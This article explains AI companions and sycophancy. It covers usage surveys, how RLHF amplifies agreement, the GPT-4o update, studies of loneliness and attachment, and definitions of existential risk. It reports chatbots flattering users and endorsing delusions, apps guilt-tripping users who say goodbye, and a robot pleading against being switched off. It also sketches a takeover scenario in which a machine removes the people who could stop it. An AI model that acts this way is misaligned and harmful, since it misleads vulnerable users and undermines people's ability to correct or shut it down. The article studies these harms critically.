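# AI companions: existential risk or ordinary harm, and how to set age limits on children's access to technology

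## What AI companions are and why they flatter and hold attention

An AI companion is an AI system with which a person has an ongoing, relationship-like exchange. Some companies sell products for this purpose. Replika gives users a persistent artificial friend or partner, and Character.AI lets them talk with invented characters. Some people instead find company in a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. Most of these products now run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies.

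Public debate about AI companions often mixes two questions. The first is what kind of danger they pose. Some people who work on AI risk think that flattering, habit-forming companions could contribute to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Others see serious but ordinary harms, which law, product design and social norms can reduce. The second question is what access children should have to companions, chatbots, phones and social media. Answering one question does not settle the other, because a product can be unsuitable for a twelve-year-old without posing an existential risk.

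### Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts as a companion any AI system that provides companionship, "regardless of its designer's intention". This definition is awkward to write into law, but it matches how people behave. Someone who opens Character.AI once to rehearse a job interview has no companion in any useful sense, while some people treat a general-purpose chatbot as a friend. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, covered US adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes. It found that 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Those figures include every kind of use, so they do not show which systems people used for companionship. But one respondent called ChatGPT "Bestie" and counted it as a friend,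 and 19% had given their chatbot a name.

The line blurs partly because fluent language is enough to suggest a mind. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression that someone is behind coherent, responsive, emotional wording, much as people see faces in clouds. They add that knowing the other party is software may not be enough to stop the reaction. If that is right, users can become attached to a chatbot that has no avatar or romantic backstory.

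### How many adults use AI this way

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend mostly on what the survey asks. In the Elon survey from May 2026, 27% of internet-using US adults counted as "AI companion users" (Rainie and Husser, 2026). The researchers screened 4,031 adults for people who use language models at least occasionally and had used them in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves. About two-thirds of the 1,000 people who qualified had used them for amusement. Only 20% of those who qualified had turned to AI when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat, which is roughly 5% and 2% of all online adults.

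Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults narrower questions in February 2026. Its chart *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) shows that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). With entertainment excluded, the two American surveys roughly agree that about one adult in twenty uses a chatbot for company.

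British figures look higher. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that 33% of adults had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 5% had used a purpose-built friend or partner, according to GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support*. Regular use was much less common, at nearly 10% weekly and 4% daily, according to eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025). Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults for *Large Language Models in the UK* and found that 31% of weekly chatbot users sought personal and emotional support. Their question gave help with important decisions as an example, so someone deciding whether to buy a house could reasonably have ticked the box. Broad wording probably explains much of the gap with Pew.

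### How training produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the cost of truth or of the user's own interests. No engineer has to want it. It can come out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into a helpful assistant, which works roughly like this:

1. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and people choose between them.
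2. Developers fit a second program, the reward model, to those choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the fitting makes differences in score match how often people prefer one answer to another: $P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.
3. Developers train the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from its earlier behaviour. In the idealised case this multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the total to one. The number $\beta$ stands for how hard the training pushes.

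If people choose agreeable answers a little too often, step 2 builds that preference into the score and step 3 enlarges it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, for a prompt containing a false belief, agreement rises exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{\beta r}$ than the correcting ones. As a made-up example, suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and the reward gives agreeing answers three times the weight of correcting ones. After training, it agrees 56% of the time (0.9 divided by 1.6). The rise in percentage points is largest when the model was already wavering, so a model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to about 3%.

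Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each question, they used publicly available reward models to score 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the best-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the questions where corrections scored higher. Optimising for human approval therefore often makes a model more truthful, but it does harm on prompts where raters prefer a false answer to a true one.

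Raters may reward a mistake because the agreeing answer feels kinder or because they hold the same wrong belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons create that arrangement, since the person who rates an answer is the person who asked for it. In April 2025 OpenAI used those ratings as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which it rolled out on 24 and 25 April. ChatGPT began to praise virtually any idea uncritically, as VentureBeat (2025) reported, and users complained that it supported outright delusions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring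 the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update combined several changes, including to user feedback, memory and the freshness of data, and that each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

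Before launch, automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the users liked the model. It later called this the wrong decision. The decision, like the training, relied on users' approval, which will not reveal that a model is too likeable. OpenAI's published specification for model behaviour has a whole section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025).

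The episode fits the theory well but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI offered its explanation as an early assessment, without an experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks.

### What developers have measured and changed since

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. The most detailed figures come from a competitor, Anthropic. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader judged 9% of these sycophantic, with higher rates for conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). The rate rose from 9% to 18% when users pushed back, and people asking about relationships pushed back most.

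Anthropic then built artificial relationship conversations around those patterns of pushback. In training, the model wrote two answers to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles, so human raters' preference for agreement did not affect this step. Claude Opus 4.7 was then sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, in a demanding test where each model had to continue real conversations in which an earlier version had already given in. The grader was itself a Claude model, and Anthropic does not credit the new data with the whole improvement because so much changes between generations.

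Even so, the result suggests that developers can limit sycophancy by adding other signals to preference comparisons. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) presents sycophancy as a structural feature of training on preferences, because a choice between two answers discards most of what a rater thinks but preserves the preference for agreement, and more comparisons can't recover the rest. That may be true of comparisons alone, but Shapira and colleagues derive an additional signal, a penalty on agreement just large enough to keep training from making the model more sycophantic than it was before. The penalty depends on a program that reliably detects agreement with a false belief, which is difficult when users imply their beliefs without stating them.

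In separate research on conversations that could weaken a user's own judgement, Anthropic found that people tended to rate these conversations well at the time but poorly once they appeared to have acted on them. A developer who collects only the early ratings therefore trains the model to favour conversations that users may later rate poorly.

### Traits that hold attention, and who profits

The bias in human ratings would affect a charity's chatbot too. But a company that measures success by how long people stay or whether they return also has a financial reason to leave flattery in place. Outsiders can't easily tell how strongly this incentive has shaped actual products. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists, among open questions for companies, whether they have compared how sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions affect retention and paid subscriptions.

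Knox and colleagues look beyond flattery to the relationship itself, and analyse four traits in detail. One is that it has no natural end. People move away, fall out and die, while a chatbot can continue indefinitely, and a company that wants to keep its customers has little reason to provide an exit. The paper reproduces a post by a Replika user who felt unable to leave and worried about how the chatbot would go on alone. The researchers suggest that designers could write in endings, and recall that some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left.

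Companions can also disappear too abruptly. A company may close or change a product because revenue is lower than expected or its strategy changes, a risk Knox and colleagues call vulnerability to product sunsetting. Even a company that profits from users' attachment to a companion can find it too expensive to maintain. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from its main interface, some users mourned the older model.

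Knox and colleagues use "high attachment anxiety" to describe the product's behaviour, such as jealousy, neediness and distress when the user leaves. Their paper cites an analysis by De Freitas and colleagues (2025), which found that popular companion apps commonly responded to a goodbye by appealing to guilt or hinting that the user was about to miss something. Companies that optimise for engagement have an obvious motive to keep such replies. The replies are the clearest example of addictive design, meaning product features that increase use by weakening a person's control over when to stop. Knox and colleagues compare this to handing a cigarette to a smoker who wants one now but also wants to quit.

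The last of the four is a tendency to make people feel protective, which a companion can do by displaying fear or suffering. Companies can turn that impulse into longer use and more revenue. In an experiment by Horstmann and colleagues (2018), participants left a small humanoid robot running more often when it objected fearfully to being switched off than when it made no objection. Knox and colleagues extrapolate from this to an "empathic shutdown problem", in which people refuse to turn off a system even though they believe it is dangerous.

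The researchers say in their paper that these causal links are hypotheses, assembled from incidents, expert discussion and science fiction. Some have more support than others. Companion apps have sent manipulative replies when users said goodbye, and users have grieved over withdrawn products, but the claim that people would refuse to shut down a dangerous system is a guess from much milder cases.

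### Warmth, use, dependence and addiction

Complaints about AI companions often confuse warmth, flattery and sycophancy. Suppose a woman with no savings and no other job tells a chatbot that she will resign tomorrow. A reply that sympathises with her exhaustion and warns her about the rent is warm without being sycophantic. Telling her, on no evidence, that she is far too brilliant for her employer is flattery, which is a form of sycophancy. A curt "Yes, resign" can be sycophantic without any warmth or praise. Knox and colleagues also distinguish warmth from sycophancy when they discuss "unconditional amiability", a warmth that persists even while the system corrects the user. They suspect that it carries its own risk, because a companion that never takes offence gives users no practice in dealing with people who do.

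Heavy use of a chatbot does not by itself show emotional dependence, which is reliance on an AI for comfort or decisions to a degree that makes coping without it hard. In Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), 24% of US adults use chatbots every day and 4% almost constantly, many of them presumably for work. Surveys seldom measure emotional dependence directly. In the Elon survey, 24% of companion users would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot", but people also miss things they can manage without. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 39% of US chatbot users feel they are growing overly dependent on AI for answers, which concerns thinking more than comfort.

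Addiction is a stronger claim still. Its usual signs are loss of control, continued use despite harm, and withdrawal. According to Tech World BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support*, the UK AI Security Institute examined an online community for people interested in AI companions and found that users described "symptoms of withdrawal" during outages, including anxiety, disrupted sleep and neglected responsibilities. These are self-descriptions from an unusually committed group. A person whose close friend stops answering may also sleep badly, so distress at an outage cannot establish addiction without the other two signs.

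Three invented cases show why the words need keeping apart.

A widower talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening. He also sees his friends at weekends, and when the service failed for three days he was mildly annoyed and read a novel. He uses the chatbot heavily, but nothing here suggests that he depends on it. There would be reason for concern if he began turning down invitations so that he could stay in and talk to it.

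A person can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot while using it very little. For example, a young manager might use one for only ten minutes a day, but consult it before answering any message from her partner, and panic and be unable to reply without it. A limit on screen time would miss this. If the chatbot also takes her side in every quarrel after hearing only her account, its sycophancy is a second problem, and she is badly placed to notice it.

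A man has deleted his companion app four times in two months and reinstalled it each time. He chats until three in the morning, his employer has warned him about lateness, and he becomes anxious and sleepless whenever he stops. He shows all three marks of addiction. Each time he closes the app, it sends him a message about how lonely it is, so addictive design is probably making things worse. A rule against such messages would remove one obstacle to his stopping, but he might still need treatment.

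## What studies show about adults who use companions

Surveys can count the people who turn to a chatbot for comfort, but the count does not show whether it helps them. Researchers have often tried to find out by comparing the well-being of people who use companions in different ways. These comparisons suffer from reverse causation, since loneliness may lead people to use companions rather than result from their use. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning chatbots at random. The trials so far have been short, and their results are milder than the surveys would suggest.

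### Loneliness and companion use

A simple comparison of users and non-users can make companions seem to cause loneliness even if they have no effect. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 adults are lonely and that companions don't affect anyone. If half of the lonely adults and a tenth of the others use companions, 100 of the 180 users (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 820 non-users (12%). A survey would find users more than four times as likely to be lonely.

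Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. About 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app. They had lower well-being than people who used it for entertainment, information or curiosity, with a coefficient of −0.48 (95% interval −0.70 to −0.25) after adjustment for age, gender, relationship status and intensity of use. People with fewer close friends and relatives were also more likely to use the app for companionship, which is consistent with reverse causation.

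The researchers report that the gap was wider among intensive users, because more intensive use went with higher well-being among people who came for other reasons (+0.30). Among companionship seekers, the two relevant terms cancel (0.30 − 0.31), so heavy and light users had about the same well-being.

Companionship seekers who were more willing to tell the chatbot personal things had lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38, or −0.30). Stanford University (2026) calls this especially striking because confiding in other people tends to have the opposite effect. But 61% of the most revealing conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. People with those troubles were probably unhappy before they started chatting, which may explain the result. The result also appeared only when the researchers identified companionship seekers by their stated main reason for using the chatbot,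 not by how they described the relationship.

Following the same people over time helps researchers study cause and effect because it shows which change came first. The psychologists Folk and Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times in a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Their paper *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* found, according to its abstract, that when people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation on a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

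Both could be true, with loneliness and chatbot use each increasing the other. Some outside event could also raise both, though breakups, an obvious candidate, were not associated with more chatbot use in this sample, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

In another year-long study, *Living with AI Companions*, the team behind the Character.AI survey contacted 1,182 users again after an average of 12 months, and 439 replied (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Earlier use had no significant direct link to later well-being once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and current use. They did find an indirect link. People who used the app heavily at the start tended to use it heavily a year later, and heavy users at that point spent less time with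 other people in person and had lower well-being. The indirect effects were tiny, at −0.02 to −0.03.

The paper's title says that companionship "predicts" lower well-being through less human contact, which is more than the design can support. The second survey measured current use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so it cannot show which changed first. Someone who began using a companion after their friends moved away would fit the same pattern. People who answered the second survey had also started with lower well-being and less intensive use than those who didn't, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for that.

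*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) combines 18 interviews with a quasi-experiment on social media posts by companion users. A quasi-experiment imitates a trial but compares groups that were not assigned at random. The posts contained more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also more expression of grief and more attention to other people. Interviewees described emotional validation and practice for social situations, as well as over-reliance and withdrawal. Posts are an imperfect guide to how people feel, since a person may start to write about loneliness because a companion has made it easier to talk about.

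### Four weeks with an assigned chatbot

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with 981 people, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questionnaires, including a four-point scale for loneliness and five-point scales for dependence and problematic use.

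None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever version they had. Although the trial randomised the conditions, it did not randomise the amount of use, so this second result has the same weakness as a survey. A lonely participant, for example, may have had more free evenings. In its own summary, OpenAI calls these links correlations and adds that people with a stronger tendency to attachment were more likely to fare badly. It also reports greater dependence after non-personal conversations, especially with heavy use, but this pattern deserves little weight given the overall null result.

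The null result does not rule out small effects, because the trial had about 330 people for each kind of voice or topic. The trial also compared versions of ChatGPT with one another, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT at all helps or harms people.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested a chatbot's friendliness more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied its "relationship-seeking", which covers humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal investment in the user. They used a steering vector, a direction $v$ in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. As the model writes, a program shifts its internal state $h$ along that direction, so that $h' = h + \lambda v$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ makes the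 model as warm and sociable as the experiment allowed, $\lambda = -1$ makes it cold and formal, and $\lambda = 0$ leaves it unchanged. A user can't talk the model out of this setting as easily as out of a written instruction.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings. The participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about emotional and personal matters or about UK policy, and 89% finished. On a scale of 0 to 100, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Attachment, however, grew. Sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Those who had talked to warm versions were also about 6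 points keener to seek AI companionship in future.

So people grew more attached to something they enjoyed less. Kirk and colleagues draw on addiction research, which separates wanting a thing from liking it. They sorted participants into four patterns, and 23% fell into the one that looks most like dependence, in which wanting rose and liking fell. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person fell into this group. When warm versions were combined with emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. These figures are not rates of addiction, because every participant had to be placed in one of the four patterns, even if their ratings barely moved, and nobody tested for loss of control.

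Warmth had no detectable effect on mental health. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between the warm and cold versions, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so a month of warmth at this dose makes at most a very small difference on average. People who talked about their feelings ended up slightly worse off than people who talked about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, those who talked about policy had improved and those who talked about their feelings had stayed the same. This suggests a missed benefit more than harm, but the comparison is weaker than the rest because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

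Attachment peaked at a moderate setting, $\lambda = 0.5$, and fell when the model became gushing. The typical model released in 2025 sat at about 0.28, so developers who made their chatbots somewhat warmer would move them towards the peak. Warm versions also raised people's belief that AI really is conscious by 5 points, though not after a single conversation.

### Short-term relief, and the difficulty of leaving

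A month with a chatbot does little for loneliness, but shorter studies suggest that the comfort users report is real, though brief. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues asked people to talk to a companion every day for a week. Participants felt less lonely after each session than before it, and they underestimated how much it would help. On four of the seven days, their loneliness after the session was significantly lower than the control group's. Loneliness also fell gradually in the control group, so some of the decline over the week was not due to the chatbot.

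According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), using an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

A longer experiment had a less favourable result. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI friend or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

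The two results are compatible because De Freitas and colleagues compared people's feelings just before and just after a chat, while the Canadian researchers looked for a lasting change. The student comparison also put the chatbot at a slight disadvantage. The pairs of students had met briefly in person beforehand, and it is unclear whether the AI remembered earlier conversations, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out. A new student who texts a classmate may also gain a friend to have lunch with, which a chatbot can't offer. The same review describes a six-week study in which a wellness-oriented companion improved students' well-being compared with students who did not get the app, so a chatbot designed to improve well-being may do better than one designed as a general friend.

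In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues also found that six popular apps gave manipulative replies to more than a third of 1,200 real goodbyes. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, the most effective of these replies increased activity after the goodbye, such as sending further messages, by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, kept people there. This is good evidence that manipulative replies keep people chatting for a few minutes, but much weaker evidence of lasting harm, partly because the replies also made some people more inclined to give up the app.

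*New Research Sheds Light on AI 'Companions'* (Iyer, 2025) summarises an analysis of 35,290 conversation excerpts from 10,149 Replika users. Of the cases in which the companion behaved harmfully, 34% involved harassment and violence, including unwanted sexual advances, and 7% involved encouragement or approval of substance abuse or self-harm. These percentages don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter such behaviour.

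### What agreement does to a quarrel

The clearest experimental evidence of harm concerns sycophancy, which can harm users even if they have no attachment to the chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested how readily 11 models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

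The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants read a dispute and imagined themselves as the person at fault. In another, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic model or one that was more willing to disagree. After the live conversation, people with the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined disputes were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points. Participants also rated the sycophantic answers about 9% better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

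In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. A likely reason is that the sycophantic model rarely mentioned the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view.

These effects are large for a single conversation, but participants only stated what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The gap between the two chatbots doesn't show which one changed people's intentions. The franker one may have persuaded some participants that they owed an apology when they didn't, and the live experiment had no outside judgment of who was right. The comparison also leaves out the most common alternative to a chatbot, a friend who hears one side of the story and agrees with it.

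Even so, the experiment isolates the answers as the cause, which the loneliness surveys cannot do. It also gives a reason to worry about repeated use, because a person who consults a sycophantic model about every argument could lose a little goodwill each time and like the model better for it. No experiment has yet followed people long enough to see whether this happens.

### Signs of addiction on Reddit

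People who feel addicted to a companion make up a small part of any general sample, so some researchers look for them in online communities. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with companions. They grouped these by the role the AI played, such as soulmate, coach or philosopher, and looked for signs of behavioural addiction.

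The risks varied with the companion's role. Romantic partners were associated with mood modification (38%) and strong attachment (15%), while disruption to daily life or offline relationships came up more often with AI coaches (25%) and guardians (19%). Agarwal and colleagues treat the role as a design concern, but reverse causation is a serious alternative explanation here too, because people whose lives are already in disorder have good reason to look for a coach.

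The researchers inferred all of this from what people wrote, without diagnosing anyone. Some of the signs are also weak evidence of addiction on their own. Mood modification means using the AI to feel better, which people also do with music. Tolerance, in the standard framework for behavioural addiction, means needing more and more of the activity. The researchers relabelled it "attachment to chatbot", which is easier to find in a post but is weaker evidence of addiction. The study is useful for showing how people experience these problems, but it can't show how common the problems are, because people who use a companion without strong feelings about it seldom post.

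### Crises and delusions

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate was also 0.15% for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania.

At the time ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. A share of 0.15% is 15 people in every 10,000, so the number showing signs of strong attachment was

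$$800{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0015 = 1{,}200{,}000.$$

The same calculation gives another 1.2 million users a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 560,000 with signs of possible psychosis or mania. These groups may overlap, so adding them up could count some people twice. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total either, because the same person may appear in many weeks. OpenAI detects the signs with automated tools, and because these events are rare, a small change in the definition or the error rate can change the total a lot.

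The figures show how many people bring a crisis to ChatGPT or have one while using it, but not how many of those crises ChatGPT caused. A product with 800 million users will have many suicidal people among them, and some will mention it to the chatbot. The figures do establish that how a chatbot responds to a crisis matters on a very large scale, whatever caused the crisis.

The trials provide little evidence about severe harm because few participants are likely to experience it. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a trial with 2,028 participants should include only one or two of them. An average effect of zero on emotional health therefore does not rule out severe harm to a very small minority.

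For that minority the evidence is mostly case reports. One of the best documented is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, who spent about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break the security of the internet. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman analysed the conversation for *The New York Times* in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025). They found that he had asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and that ChatGPT had reassured him each time. He began to give up the belief when he put the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that it was very unlikely to be true.

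A transcript like this is strong evidence that a model repeatedly endorsed a false belief to a man who was asking whether he should doubt it. But a single case can't show whether he would have formed some other delusion without ChatGPT, or how many people had similar conversations and dismissed them. Counting cases doesn't solve this. As a rough illustration, suppose that one person in 4,000 develops a psychotic illness for the first time each year. Among 800 million users, that would mean 200,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of those people would have chat histories full of their delusions. To show that chatbots add to the total, researchers would need to compare rates of illness between similar people with different exposure to chatbots, or before and after a change in the product.

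Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are reading court documents about alleged chatbot harms to see how users' relationships with the chatbots developed (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). They also plan to simulate conversations between chatbots and artificial users so that developers could test for unhealthy attachment before release. The project has not yet produced results. Court documents are biased, since people sue only when something has gone wrong, but they can show which warning signs came early enough for someone to act on them.

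### What is established for adults

The experiments give fairly good evidence of two harms. Sycophantic answers make people surer that they are right and less willing to make amends, at least immediately afterwards. Over a month, warm, relationship-seeking chatbots produce more attachment than cold ones without making people healthier or happier. Companions also relieve loneliness for a short time, though texting another person seems to help more, for people who have that option.

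Studies have not proved that companions make the average adult lonelier. The year-long surveys give some support for this, but the effects are small, and much of the evidence is consistent with loneliness leading people to use companions. None of the trials lasted longer than six weeks, so companions could still have a slow effect over years. Severe harm is well documented in individual cases, but no one knows how common it is. With hundreds of millions of users, even a very rare effect would hurt many people, which is reason enough for developers to guard against it before anyone has measured the rate.

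## What makes a risk existential

An existential risk is one that endangers humanity's future, a meaning the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term in 2002. A product can hurt millions of people without posing such a risk, so the number of people harmed is not enough to show whether AI companions pose one.

### The definitions and the three tests

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he revised this to a risk that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...". The word "premature" matters because humanity will eventually die out anyway, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life.

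In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gives a shorter definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and defines an existential risk as one that threatens such destruction. Neither author limits "humanity" to the biological species. Descendants who had evolved into something else, but lived well, would count as a continuation of humanity.

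The definitions imply three tests:

- **Scope.** The outcome must affect humanity as a whole, including future generations. Bostrom classes genocide as a local risk, although it is terminal for the people it destroys.
- **Severity.** Humanity must die out or lose most of its potential. Ord leaves the threshold vague, but says that very little may remain.
- **Permanence.** Humanity must have no realistic way back. Bostrom's harshest example of a risk that fails this test is a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade. He calls such risks "endurable", and adds that this does not make them acceptable.

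Ord's wording doesn't mention permanence, but he intends it, as Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She also shows why the test should not require recovery to be strictly impossible. If a dictatorship took over the world and had a 99% chance of lasting until humanity died out, the 1% chance of it ending sooner would hardly make it a lesser kind of disaster.

Greaves therefore suggests measuring potential by expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. Let $E$ be the expected value of the future now, $E_C$ its expected value if event $C$ happened, and $E_X$ its expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. Then $C$ is an existential catastrophe when

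$$E - E_C > \alpha\,(E - E_X),$$

where $\alpha$ is a large fraction, perhaps 0.5 or 0.9. As a made-up example, put the future's value at 100 today and at 0 after extinction. If the dictatorship leaves a 99% chance of a future worth 2 and a 1% chance of one worth 100, $E_C$ is about 3. The world has lost 97% of what extinction would take away, so the takeover qualifies under either threshold.

### Global catastrophes, systemic risks and widespread harm

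People often use "existential" for dangers that fail at least one of these tests. A global catastrophic risk is, loosely, one that could seriously damage human well-being around the world. The research group Convergence Analysis warns against using "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" interchangeably, because most global catastrophes would leave humanity's long-term potential largely intact. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, killed millions of people across every inhabited continent but did not come close to ending civilisation.

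The term "systemic risk" describes how harm spreads. For example, when one bank fails, its creditors may be unable to pay their own debts, and sound banks can then get into trouble too. The damage may range from a brief downturn to a depression, so a risk can be systemic without being existential.

Serious harm can be widespread without spreading from one person to another. Even if ChatGPT had caused every suicidal crisis that OpenAI detects among its users each week, this would be a public health emergency but not yet a threat to humanity's survival or potential. Many personal tragedies do not amount to an existential risk unless they also damage something that humanity as a whole cannot replace.

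### The decisive and accumulative pathways

An existential catastrophe need not be quick. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause one. On the decisive pathway, abrupt, large-scale events drive humanity extinct or cause "an unrecoverable decline in its potential". Her main example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine takes control of the world's resources and removes the people who might switch it off.

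On the accumulative pathway, smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken society's resilience, meaning its capacity to absorb shocks and correct itself, "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". When resilience is low, a modest trigger could have an enormous effect. For example, an electricity grid running at its limit may go dark after losing a single power station, a loss that can go unnoticed when the grid has spare capacity.

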